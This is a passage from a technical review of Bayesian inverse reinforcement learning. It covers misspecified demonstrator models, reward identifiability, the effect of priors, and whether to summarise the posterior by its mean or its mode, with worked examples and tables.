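The proof also gives a different interpretation of the log 3. In the econometric model, the agent sees the shocks on the three paths when it reaches the second junction and takes the best one. The largest of three independent Gumbel shocks with mean zero has an expected value of log 3. This makes the second branch worth more to the agent, so it would choose the two branches equally often only if the single path had a higher known reward. Whether log 3 is a real preference or an artefact depends on whether the demonstrator benefits from having more options.

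Econometrics also offers a way to remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. The classical method, which Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), relies on an "anchor" action whose reward the observer already knows in every state. To see how this works, let rewards depend on the action and set α = 1. The model implies log P(a | s) = Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s). Applying this to the anchor action a₀ gives

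V_soft(s) = R(s,a₀) + γE[V_soft(s′) | s,a₀] − log P(a₀ | s).

There is one such linear equation per state, so the observer can solve for V_soft and then calculate the reward of every other action. The scale of the reward still depends on the assumed size of the shocks. If the anchor rewards are zero, doubling that size doubles every inferred reward.

### When α is too high or too low

Only the product of α and the reward affects behaviour, so a wrong α is harmless if the observer can rescale the reward to compensate. It matters more when the observer can't, for instance because they must choose from a fixed list of candidates. Suppose the true rewards in the left–right example are 0.5 and 0, but α is only 0.2, and the demonstrator goes right 63 times out of 100, as the model predicts. The observer compares the true reward with the trivial reward (0, 0).

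| Assumed α | Likelihood of (0.5, 0) relative to (0, 0) |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 30 |
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

If the observer assumes an α that is five times too low, the evidence is weaker but still favours the true reward. If α is five times too high, the 37 choices of "left" look almost impossible for a demonstrator who prefers the right, so the observer concludes that the demonstrator has no preference. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) likewise finds that overestimating the coefficient is particularly harmful across several kinds of biased and noisy behaviour, and that inferring it helps. But the observer needs other information about scale to estimate α separately from the reward.

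The same person may also need a different α in different tasks. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the Boltzmann rule by considering people who accept any result that is good enough. Among all choice rules with a given expected loss relative to the best option, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy, and α falls as the accepted loss rises. In the left–right example with rewards of 0.5 and 0, α = 1 gives an expected loss of 0.17. If the stakes were a tenth as large, choosing at random would lose only 0.135, so α would be 0 for someone who tolerates a loss of 0.17.

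### Which wrong models still give the right answer?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator are harmless. They assume finitely many states and actions, and an observer who sees the demonstrator's entire policy, as if from unlimited data. The observer picks a reward that reproduces this policy under the assumed model. The paper's weaker standard of success requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and its stronger standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

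The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard if the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and its most probable actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. The probabilities of the other actions can otherwise take any form. The model therefore tolerates sparse errors if the demonstrator chooses evenly between equally good actions. It also tolerates an α that varies between states. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes such an α but does not test it systematically.

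The stronger standard requires the demonstrator to follow the Boltzmann rule with a single α, though its value can be wrong and can even depend on the reward. The maximum causal entropy model also ranks all policies correctly only if α is its only error. A model that assumes perfect optimality fails even the weaker standard if it contains any error.

These results do not mean that an observer can swap the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. In the branch example, suppose the single path is better by 0.5 and the demonstrator follows maximum causal entropy. The demonstrator then takes the single path only 35% of the time, because the other branch has three paths. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice will infer that the other branch is better by 0.60, and more data will make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

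A wrong discount factor γ or transition function also breaks the guarantee for all the standard models if the reward is unrestricted. For the discount factor, the actions must also affect what happens next. The result for γ surprised Skalse and Abate, since researchers often choose its value somewhat arbitrarily.

Suppose a demonstrator can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 after five more steps. It discounts by 0.8 per step, so the delayed reward is worth 2 × 0.8⁵ = 0.66, and with α = 1 it takes the immediate reward 59% of the time. The observer knows that the immediate reward is 1 but wrongly assumes γ = 0.9, so it infers a delayed reward of 0.66/0.9⁵ = 1.11 from the same choices. At γ = 0.9, the true delayed reward would be worth 1.18 now, so waiting is optimal under the true reward, but taking the immediate reward is optimal under the inferred one.

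Restricting the possible rewards can prevent such failures. For example, if only one transition can have a non-zero reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate note that their standards require exact agreement, and that a slightly wrong γ will presumably give similar policies.

### Wrong beliefs and unfinished learning

People may also have false beliefs about the environment. In the left–right example, a demonstrator who thinks each action always reaches its own side sees a gap of 9(r_R − r_L) between the two actions instead of 5.4(r_R − r_L). If r_R − r_L is actually 0.3, this demonstrator behaves exactly like one with accurate beliefs and a difference of 0.5.

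Wei and colleagues infer the reward and the demonstrator's beliefs together. They note that the data alone cannot distinguish a high reward from a falsely optimistic view of the environment. To reduce this ambiguity, they favour beliefs that fit the transitions in the data, and weight this preference by how accurate they expect the demonstrator to be. They call this a prior, but it depends on the data, so it works more like a second likelihood. Their algorithms seek the MAP estimate rather than the full posterior, and outperformed earlier offline IRL methods on simulated robot-control tasks.

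The 2007 model also assumes that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time, which is false if the demonstrator is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models such a demonstrator as a Boltzmann chooser whose estimate of the reward changes. In the version without states, it assumes that the total error of these estimates over T steps grows no faster than T^c for some c below 1, so the average error goes to zero. With c = 0.5, the bound on the average error falls tenfold when the record is 100 times as long. The model needs this assumption because the Boltzmann rule does not describe learning or exploration.

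### Can IRL tolerate a moderately wrong model?

Exact agreement is a demanding standard, so later work measures how large the errors can get. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards after removing differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. They remove potential shaping and changes that keep each action's expected reward the same, scale both rewards to length 1, and take half the remaining distance. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

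The left–right example shows one way this can happen. When α is 1, the demonstrator goes right with probability 0.501 if r_R − r_L is 0.001, and with probability 0.499 if it is −0.001. Changing the policy by less than 0.003 therefore reverses the inferred preference, which is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale.

The observer can't tell from these probabilities how much the demonstrator would lose by going the wrong way. A demonstrator with such weak preferences would lose only 0.0054 in return, which would make the problem a technicality, but the same probabilities also fit a demonstrator with α = 0.001 and a difference of 1, who would lose 5.4.

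Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) argue in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that reward inference usually tolerates moderate errors in the human model. They measure error in the single best-fitting vector of reward parameters θ by squared distance, and error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrator's real action probabilities to the assumed ones.

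Hong and colleagues first prove that if actions are continuous, then for any data set and any assumed model there is a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. They construct this demonstrator by raising the model's probability of actions in tiny intervals around the observed ones, only under the true reward. The intervals are so narrow that the KL divergence between the demonstrator and the model stays small. Hong and colleagues consider this construction too adversarial to be likely in practice.

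Their positive theorem bounds the expected error:

E|θ_inferred − θ_true|² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

This divergence is computed under the true reward and averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. The theorem assumes that a unique θ fits best and that the action probabilities are strongly log-concave in θ, meaning their logarithms curve downwards by at least c in every direction.

The printed proof has a gap. It drops a term as though it were a KL divergence, but the term can have either sign because it averages over actions taken under the true reward, not the inferred one. A simpler proof works with unlimited data and requires strong log-concavity only of the assumed model. The expected log-likelihood at the inferred θ exceeds that at the true θ by at least (c/2)|θ_inferred − θ_true|². This difference equals the KL divergence at the true θ minus the divergence at the inferred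 θ. The second divergence can't be negative, so the stated bound follows.

In the left–right example, let θ = r_R − r_L, and suppose its true value is 0.5. The demonstrator's α is 0.8, but the observer assumes it is 1 and infers that θ is 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.012. If θ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, then c is 1.7 and the theorem bounds the error at 0.12, close to the actual error of 0.10. If θ can range from −2 to 2, c falls to 0.0006 and the bound rises to 6.3, which is larger than the whole range. So the theorem is informative only if the observer can rule out demonstrators who choose almost perfectly.

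Strong log-concavity also fails for an unrestricted reward, because adding the same constant to every state's reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the log-likelihood has no curvature in that direction. Hong and colleagues themselves give a navigation example where a natural policy violates the condition. Skalse and Abate criticise this assumption. They also criticise the use of squared distance, because rewards that are close together can rank policies in opposite orders.

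The experiments are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, the unknown parameter was the reward at a goal. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated the risk of slipping in a random direction or discounted the future too heavily. In a Lunar Lander game, the unknown was the position of the landing pad, and the demonstrators misjudged the engine's power or had not finished training. In all these tests, the reward error rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

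Hong and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander. They then moved the assumed model gradually from a near-optimal policy to this human one, and the inferred landing position became steadily more accurate. The final model matched the demonstrator by construction, so the informative result is that the intermediate models produced no large errors. However, each experiment had only one unknown number, within a known range. In a problem with many unknown rewards, an error in the human model could cause one reward to be overestimated and another underestimated, and these experiments could not have revealed that kind of error.

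Even when the bound holds, relying on the inferred reward can lead to the wrong action. In the delayed-reward example, the KL divergence is only 0.034. Between the inferred value of 1.11 and the true value of 2, c is about 0.085, so the bound allows an error of 0.90, just above the actual 0.89. Moderate misspecification is tolerable here if the observer wants a rough estimate of the delayed reward, but not if the observer must use the estimate to decide whether to wait.

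### Estimating the likelihood from examples

An observer can estimate the likelihood from other agents whose rewards are known, instead of choosing a formula for the demonstrator. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) do this with their method, KD-BIRL, in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One of their reasons is that likelihoods based on Q* may give "irrational" posterior updates.

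Mandyam and colleagues take their standard of rationality from a 2016 framework by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker. One of its conditions concerns two observations, x and y, that fit every reward outside some set equally well. If x fits the rewards inside the set worse than y does, the set's posterior probability must be lower after x than after y. Mandyam and colleagues offer a counterexample in which this probability is supposedly 0.3873 after x and 0.3775 after y.

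The first number is an arithmetic error. The expression they give for it, e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹), equals 0.269, so the example satisfies the condition. No Q-function can violate this condition under their update rule. The set's posterior probability is A/(A + B), where A is the total weight inside the set and B is the total weight outside it, so lowering A while B stays the same always lowers the probability. The stronger reason to avoid a Q*-based likelihood is that it may describe the demonstrator badly.

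KD-BIRL needs a training set of m examples (s_j, a_j, R_j), each of which records an action by an agent with a known reward. For a candidate reward R, it estimates the probability of an observed pair (s,a) as

Σ_j K(distance from (s,a) to (s_j,a_j)) · K′(distance from R to R_j) / Σ_j K′(distance from R to R_j).

K and K′ are kernels, which give nearby examples more weight than distant ones. The estimate is therefore high if agents with rewards similar to R often took similar actions in similar states. The likelihood is the product of these estimates over all the demonstrations. The sampler can evaluate new rewards without planning, but in simulated tasks creating the training set still requires a planner.

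Mandyam and colleagues prove that, as both data sets grow, the posterior concentrates on rewards that produce the same behaviour as the true one. The training rewards must cover the space of possible rewards, and the theorem does not specify how much data is enough. The training agents must also choose in the same way as the demonstrator. If they are optimal simulated agents and the demonstrator is a person, the estimated likelihood is misspecified too.

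The results depend heavily on the number of unknown rewards. On a 2 × 2 grid, the posterior was comparable to ordinary Bayesian IRL's. On a 5 × 5 grid with 25 separate rewards, the average inferred reward explained the behaviour but was clearly wrong in some states. The method did better on a 10 × 10 grid where the reward depended on only two features, the agent's coordinates. It recovered the signs and relative sizes of their weights.

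Mandyam and colleagues also tested a simulator of sepsis treatment, compressing its 47 inputs into three features. For four true rewards, KD-BIRL's samples led to a smaller loss of value than Chan and van der Schaar's variational method, especially with fewer than 1,000 demonstrations. But the training agents and the demonstrator all followed policies optimised for their own rewards, so the comparison does not show how KD-BIRL handles human mistakes.

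## How much of the answer comes from the prior?

Some changes to a reward leave the likelihood exactly the same, so no number of demonstrations can help the observer tell the original reward from the changed one. The posterior gives such rewards the same relative probabilities as the prior did. Which of them the prior favors often has little effect on the inferred policy while the environment stays the same, but it can reverse the policy when the environment changes.

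### Changes that leave the likelihood the same

The simplest case is adding a constant c to the reward of every state. This raises every Q* value by c/(1−γ), which multiplies the numerator of the Boltzmann likelihood and every term of its normaliser by exp(αc/(1−γ)). The factor cancels, so the likelihood does not change.

A reward can be described by its average m over all n states and each state's deviation from that average. The likelihood depends only on the deviations, so the distribution of m given the deviations is the same in the posterior as in the prior. If the prior on each state's reward is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation σ, m is also independent of the deviations, and its standard deviation stays at σ/√n whatever the demonstrator does.

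This matters in the left–right example if the agent gets a third option, which is to leave at once for a return of 0. Suppose a very long record has established that r_R − r_L is 0.5. Going right is worth 9m + 1.35, where m is the average of r_R and r_L, so the best choice depends on m. With Gaussian priors of standard deviation 1, the posterior probability that going right beats leaving is 58% if the priors are centred on 0, 95% if they are centred on 1, and 11% if they are centred on −1. More demonstrations of the old choice would not bring these figures closer together.

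Much more of the reward is undetermined when it can depend on transitions. Potential shaping with a function Φ lowers the Q* value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). This shift cancels in the likelihood just as a constant does, but Φ can take a different value in each state, so there are n free directions instead of one.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for a maximum causal entropy demonstrator whose rewards depend on states and actions, these n directions are the only ambiguity. The observer can assign any value v(s) to each state, and exactly one reward then reproduces the policy:

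R(s,a) = (1/α) log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) v(s′)

An environment with 100 states and four actions has 400 rewards, one for each state-action pair. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to one, so 100 degrees of freedom in the reward remain undetermined. If rewards also depend on the next state, there are 40,000 of them, and the policy still supplies only 300 numbers. Skalse and colleagues showed that the Boltzmann model leaves the same ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also change arbitrarily on events that have zero probability under the demonstrator's policy.

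Restricting rewards to states, as Ramachandran and Amir did, removes most of these directions but not always all of them. Suppose every action on a bridge leads to a tollbooth that can be reached only from the bridge. With γ = 0.9, raising the bridge's reward by 0.9 and lowering the tollbooth's by 1 changes no comparison between actions, because the agent always reaches the tollbooth one step after the bridge and the two changes cancel after discounting. Cao and colleagues give the general condition for deterministic environments. Call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The policy determines the state rewards up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states.

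Observing the demonstrator in a second environment can also help. Cao and colleagues proved that two policies for the same reward usually determine that reward up to a constant if the discount factors or transition probabilities differ enough between the environments.

An unknown α adds one more ambiguity, since only its product with the reward affects behaviour. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* puts a gamma prior on α and samples it along with the reward. Suppose α is either 0.5 or 5 with equal prior probability, r_R and r_L have standard Gaussian priors, and a very long record shows that α(r_R − r_L) is 0.5. The odds settle at 7.8 to 1 in favour of α = 0.5, and a longer record does not change them. They favour 0.5 because the prior density of a product near 0.5 is higher when α is 0.5 than when it is 5.

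### A flat prior without bounds has no posterior

Ramachandran and Amir suggested the improper prior P(R) = 1 over all real-valued rewards for observers who do not want to choose a bound R_max. An improper prior has an infinite integral, so it is acceptable only if its product with the likelihood has a finite one. Here the normalised likelihood is constant in m, so the integral of the product over m is infinite for every possible set of demonstrations. A sampler would keep running without raising a warning while the average reward drifted without limit.

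Fixing one state's reward at zero removes the drift in m, but the integral can still be infinite. This happens if r_L is fixed at 0 and the demonstrator always goes right, because the likelihood then approaches 1 as r_R grows. The integral becomes finite once the demonstrator has gone each way at least once.

Non-Bayesian methods also have to deal with rewards that fit the data equally well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds a normalisation condition that selects one reward from each set of equivalent ones. In Bayesian terms, this is a prior that fixes the reward exactly in the directions the data don't constrain.

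### Five priors and their assumptions

The 2007 paper proposes four proper priors that treat states independently, or nearly so, and one that links neighbouring states. The table gives their densities up to a constant factor.

| Prior | Density | What it assumes | Log-concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | constant for −R_max ≤ r ≤ R_max | only the range is known | yes |
| Gaussian | exp(−r²/(2σ²)) | most rewards are small and very large ones are rare | yes |
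| Laplace | exp(−abs(r)/(2σ)) | most rewards are near zero and a few are large | yes |
| Beta | 1/√((r/R_max)(1 − r/R_max)) for 0 < r < R_max | rewards lie near one end of the range or the other | no |
| Ising | exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)) | neighbouring states have related rewards | no |

Among rewards with equal likelihood, the most probable one differs across the first three priors. Suppose the demonstrations show that a goal state is better by exactly 1 than each of nine other states, which are all equally good. The most probable reward under the Gaussian prior is 0.9 at the goal and −0.1 elsewhere, while under the Laplace prior it is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Under a uniform prior between −1 and 1, all goal rewards from 0 to 1 are equally probable, as long as the other rewards are lower by 1.

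The Gaussian prior is the most convenient of the three for sampling because it adds a curvature of 1/σ² to the log-posterior in every direction, including those where the likelihood is flat. The Laplace prior adds curvature only at zero, and the uniform prior only restricts the reward to a box. None of them makes the Boltzmann posterior log-concave, because they don't remove the kinks in Q*.

Ramachandran and Amir recommend the uniform prior for an observer who is "completely agnostic", but this prior carries strong assumptions. With 100 states and R_max = 1, the average reward has a standard deviation of only 0.058, so the observer starts almost certain that this average is close to zero. Demonstrations can correct this only indirectly, when the differences between states are so large that the bounds rule out some averages.

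A uniform prior on rewards is not uniform over behaviour. In the room with two objects, entering is optimal if at least one has a positive reward, which has a prior probability of 3/4. With ten objects, that probability is 99.9%. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that priors built around one environment can be biased towards some policies in another, even if only the discount factor differs.

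### Beta and Ising priors

Ramachandran and Amir intended the Beta prior for planning problems, where most states have low or negative rewards and a few goal states have high ones, but their formula excludes negative rewards and is symmetric. It gives each state a 20% chance of a reward in the top tenth of the range and the same chance of one in the bottom tenth. For an environment with 100 states and one goal, the prior's expected number of goals is about 20. A Beta distribution with unequal exponents would fit their description better.

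The Beta density is also infinite at both ends. The normalised likelihood is positive everywhere, so the posterior density is infinite wherever any state's reward reaches 0 or R_max. No MAP reward exists, and a gradient search could push rewards to 0 or R_max regardless of the demonstrations. The posterior is still a proper distribution with a well-defined mean. Sampling is easier after the substitution r = R_max sin²θ, because the prior is then uniform in θ between 0 and π/2.

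The Ising prior comes from a physical model of magnets in which neighbouring atoms influence each other. Ramachandran and Amir applied it to adventure games, where a state is a list of yes-or-no features such as whether the player has a key. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one feature. Once the player has the treasure, it doesn't matter whether a door is locked, so states that differ only in the lock often have similar rewards. The printed formula has a minus sign, so J must be negative for the prior to favour similar rewards in neighbouring states.

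This prior is log-concave only when J is zero. For two neighbours with J = −1 and H = 0, the log-density is r₁r₂, which equals 1 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 0 at their midpoint. Strong coupling in a large game produces two separate regions of high probability, one where nearly all rewards are high and another where nearly all are low. The likelihood differs little between them, since moving from one to the other is close to subtracting a constant from every reward. A walk that changes one reward at a time may therefore stay in either region for a long time. Penalising squared differences between neighbours instead would give a log-concave prior, though it would need another term to fix the average reward.

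In the 2007 experiment, the researchers filled dungeons with objects from a common-sense knowledge base and compared the Ising prior with Gaussian and uniform ones. The Ising prior gave significantly smaller errors in the inferred rewards. They plotted only the reward error, so the comparison does not show whether the policies also improved.

### A better reward estimate with no better policy

Choi and Kim, who argue for using the posterior's mode (the MAP estimate), measured how the prior affects both weight error and policy loss. They divided a 24 × 24 grid into square regions and gave each region a weight, which set the reward of every cell in it. They drew the weights from a Gaussian centred on zero and limited them to between −1 and 1. The learner saw ten trajectories of 50 steps from an optimal demonstrator. The table compares MAP rewards under a uniform prior and under the true Gaussian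 prior, with results averaged over ten training sets. Weight error is the straight-line distance from the true weights, and policy loss is the value lost by following the inferred reward.

| Number of weights | Weight error, uniform | Weight error, Gaussian | Policy loss, uniform | Policy loss, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 4.45 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 144 | 8.46 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
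| 576 | 13.87 | 2.40 | 1.06 | 0.40 |

With 36 weights, the true prior cut the weight error by four fifths, but the policy loss barely moved. This is because many large changes to the weights have no effect on the best policy. Each cell belongs to exactly one region, so adding 0.5 to all 36 weights adds the same constant to every reward, which produces a weight error of 3 and no policy loss. The scale of the weights doesn't affect the policy either, and with an optimal demonstrator and a uniform prior, the likelihood tends to push the weights towards their bounds.

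A method can also have a small weight error and still produce a bad policy. In the same 36-weight problem, maximum margin planning had a weight error of 0.85, almost as low as the Gaussian prior's, but its policy loss was 10.74.

Much of the improvement in weight error probably comes from the prior pulling every weight towards zero. Choi and Kim give the variance of the true weights as 0.1. Guessing zero for every weight, which uses no information about the demonstrator, would then have an error of about 1.9, less than half the uniform prior's 4.45. The results for larger problems suggest that 0.1 was the standard deviation. In that case, the all-zero guess would have an error of 2.4 with 576 weights, the same as the Gaussian prior's, and 0.6 with 36 weights, lower than the Gaussian prior's 0.83.

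The prior does affect the policy when data are scarce. With 576 weights, each cell has its own reward, and the 500 choices in the demonstrations are too few to visit every cell. In this case, the Gaussian prior cut the policy loss by more than half.

### Gaussian-process priors

A Gaussian-process prior links the rewards of similar states, which allows an observer to estimate rewards in places the demonstrator never visited. Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, treat the reward as an unknown function of a state's features x. The rewards of any set of states have a joint Gaussian distribution, with covariance

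k(x_i, x_j) = β exp(−½ (x_i − x_j)ᵀ Λ (x_i − x_j)).

Here β sets the size of the rewards, and the diagonal matrix Λ sets how much each feature matters. If a feature's entry in Λ is zero, the reward does not depend on that feature. The method learns β, Λ and the rewards u at a limited set of feature values, called inducing points, and interpolates the remaining rewards from these. It uses the maximum causal entropy likelihood and searches for a single best estimate instead of sampling the posterior.

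Learning Λ together with the rewards can bring back the trivial reward. The logarithm of the prior density contains the term −½ log|K|, where K is the covariance matrix of the inducing points. If Λ makes two points indistinguishable, the determinant |K| falls to zero and this term grows without limit. Ordinary regression avoids the problem because the outputs are noisy observations that the function has to fit. In IRL the outputs are unknown, so the search can set them all to zero, which lowers the likelihood by only a finite amount while the prior density becomes infinite.

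Levine and colleagues prevent this by assuming some noise in the positions of the inducing points and adding −½ tr(K⁻²) to the log-density. For two points with β = 1 and a correlation of 0.99, −½ log|K| raises the log-density by about 2, while the added term lowers it by about 5,000.

One test used simulated highway driving, where people demonstrated driving fast but slowing down near police cars. The method's learned reward correctly penalised speeding near the police, while the earlier methods in the comparison did not capture this relationship accurately. In grid worlds with randomly placed coloured objects, irrelevant colours also harmed the method's performance less than that of the earlier methods.

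### Several demonstrators with different rewards

If the demonstrations come from people who want different things, a single reward may fit none of them. Choi and Kim handle this in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* with a Dirichlet process, a prior that does not fix the number of reward functions in advance. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar mixture to divide a set of observations into groups, so that a simple reward can explain each group.

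*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) builds on Choi and Kim's method. Its sampler reassigns the trajectories to groups one at a time. A trajectory joins an existing group with probability proportional to the number of other trajectories in the group times its likelihood under the group's reward. It starts a new group with probability proportional to a concentration parameter times its likelihood under a reward drawn from the prior. The sampler then updates each group's reward with a random-walk step.

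The main test used 20 trajectories from two types of simulated expert, one that sought red objects and avoided blue ones, and one that did the opposite. With a concentration of 5, the expected number of groups under the prior is about 8.5. After 500 passes through the data, the sampler had found two groups and assigned every trajectory correctly, so the demonstrations outweighed the prior in this test.

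The reward weights were much less accurate. After both were scaled to length 1, the inferred and true weights were 1.355 apart on average, close to the 1.41 between two unit vectors at right angles. This may be partly because the default grid contained no blue objects. Weights on an absent colour don't affect behaviour, so their posterior is the same as their prior.

The sampler can also divide the trajectories among several processors, or workers, and merge their results after each pass. The table gives the results of 100 passes. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the groups match the true expert types, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one.

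| Workers | Time (seconds) | Speedup | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.15 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.91 | 2.76 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.70 | 4.24 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.58 | 4.79 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.28 | 4.00 | 0.035 |

Eight workers gave the largest speedup but made the grouping almost useless. Each worker updates the rewards separately, and the merging step combines two groups only if their weights agree to within one millionth, so small random differences split one group into several. With 16 workers, the sampler reported 16 to 18 groups instead of two. Updating the weights in a single process and using the workers only for the assignments should avoid this.

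## Should the posterior be summarised by its mean or its mode?

The choice depends on how the summary will be used. An agent that plans with the posterior mean maximises its expected return under the posterior, while one that plans with the mode (the MAP reward) is often more likely to copy the demonstrator. Neither summary shows how wrong the agent might be, so cautious planning, performance bounds and choosing what to ask the demonstrator all require the full posterior.

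### The mean-reward theorem

Ramachandran and Amir define a policy's loss in a state as the optimal return from that state minus the policy's own return, both under the true reward. They prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected loss over the posterior.

The proof relies on returns being linear in the reward. If an agent starts in state s and follows a fixed policy π, let w(s,x) be its expected discounted number of visits to state x. Its return is Σ_x w(s,x)R(x), and averaging over the posterior gives

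E[V^π(s;R)] = Σ_x w(s,x) E[R(x)].

The right-hand side is the return of π under the mean reward, so the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected return from every state. The loss also contains the optimal return V*(s;R), whose average does not depend on π, so the same policy minimises the expected loss in every state.

The argument holds for any transition probabilities, so if the environment changes but the reward doesn't, planning with the same mean reward still gives the highest expected return. However, the proof assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while acting, and an agent that can ask questions may do better.

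Ramachandran and Amir combine the losses of all the states with a p-norm, which raises each loss to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. They claim the theorem "for all p". Their proof covers p = 1, where the norm is the plain sum, because the expected sum is the sum of the expected losses. But for other values of p, the expected norm also depends on which losses occur together.

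In a small counterexample, an agent starts at X or Y and must go left or right, and two rewards are equally probable.

| Choice | Loss under first reward | Loss under second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left at X | 10 | 0 |
| Right at X | 0 | 11 |
| Left at Y | 0 | 10 |
| Right at Y | 11 | 0 |

Going left at both X and Y is optimal for the mean reward, with an expected loss of 5 in each state. Under either reward, this policy loses 10 in exactly one state, so the p-norm of its losses is always 10. Going right at X and left at Y has a higher expected sum of losses, 10.5 instead of 10. But it loses nothing under the first reward, so its expected 2-norm is 7.4 and its expected largest loss is 5.5. The theorem therefore holds for the sum, or any weighted sum such as an average over starting states, but not for every p.

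### Choi and Kim's five-state chain

Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean averages over the entire space of rewards, including infinitely many that are inconsistent with the demonstrations. The mean can then lead to a policy that the demonstrator would not follow.

Their example is a chain of five states, s₁ to s₅, with γ = 0.9. Action a₁ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, while a₂ always moves to s₁. The true rewards are 0.1 at s₁, 1 at s₅ and 0 elsewhere, which makes a₁ optimal everywhere. The observer sees the optimal action in every state and must infer the rewards of s₁ and s₅, which lie between 0 and 1. The optimal policy for the posterior mean takes a₂ in s₁ with Gaussian priors, and in both s₁ and s₂ with a uniform prior. The mode gives the correct policy in both cases.

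The mistake more than halves the return for an agent in s₁. If a move past the end of the chain leaves the agent in place, the definitions give an optimal return of 2.14 from s₁. An agent that takes a₂ there never leaves, so it collects 0.1 at every step, for a return of 1.

The same calculation shows why the mean goes wrong. Action a₁ is optimal everywhere only if the reward of s₅ is at least 3.88 times that of s₁, which is true in just 13% of the square of possible rewards. The demonstration in s₁ does little to correct this. Under the true reward, a₁ is better there by only 0.11, so a Boltzmann demonstrator with α = 1 would choose it 53% of the time.

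The Gaussian version also gives the mode an advantage. Choi and Kim say they set the prior mean to the true reward, but restricting the rewards to between 0 and 1 moves the mean to about 0.47 for s₁ and 0.54 for s₅, while the prior's mode stays at the true reward.

### Why both claims can be true

The theorem concerns average loss over the posterior, while Choi and Kim want a policy that agrees with the demonstrator. These goals can conflict. Suppose there are two candidate rewards, equally probable at first. Going right is worth 0.2 more than going left under the first reward and 1 less under the second. With α = 1, one observation of "right" raises the probability of the first reward to 0.67.

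The mode is now the first reward, so an agent that uses it goes right. Its expected loss is 0.33, because it loses 1 if the second reward is true. An agent that uses the mean reward goes left, which has an expected loss of only 0.13. It thereby allows for the possibility that the demonstration was a mistake and that copying it would lead to a large loss. After three observations of "right", the evidence is strong enough that an agent using either summary goes right.

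A larger α would also remove the disagreement. The rewards that make the demonstrated policy optimal form a convex set, so if all the posterior probability were in this set, the mean would be too. The mean can fall outside only because the Boltzmann likelihood leaves probability on rewards under which the demonstrator made mistakes. If the observer knows that the demonstrator never errs, as in the chain, the likelihood should reflect this. Switching to the mode compensates indirectly for an α that is too low.

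### A gradient search with stored policies

Choi and Kim find the mode by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving the reward a short distance in the direction that raises the posterior. Computing the gradient requires a matrix inverse and the optimal policy for the current reward.

To avoid repeating this work, the algorithm stores each optimal policy it finds, together with the linear inequalities that a reward must satisfy for the policy to be optimal. After each move, it does the following:

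1. Check whether the new reward satisfies the current policy's inequalities. If so, keep that policy.
2. Otherwise, look for a stored policy whose inequalities the reward does satisfy.
3. If there is none, solve the planning problem and store the new policy and its inequalities.

PolicyWalk makes a similar check but stores only the policy for its current reward. In Choi and Kim's tests, storing policies and gradients made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast.

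### Earlier algorithms as searches for a mode

Choi and Kim prove that several older IRL algorithms compute MAP rewards under a likelihood proportional to exp(βf), where β is a scale factor and f measures how well a reward fits the demonstrations.

| Algorithm | What f measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from sampled trajectories | demonstrator's return minus optimal return | uniform |
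| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | the same difference, or its square | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | the smallest advantage over the demonstrator on any feature | uniform |
| Policy matching | minus the squared difference between predicted and observed action frequencies | uniform |
| MaxEnt | log-probability of the trajectories | uniform |

(The squared version of maximum margin planning needs a minus sign, which the printed theorem omits. Without it, a worse fit would raise the likelihood.)

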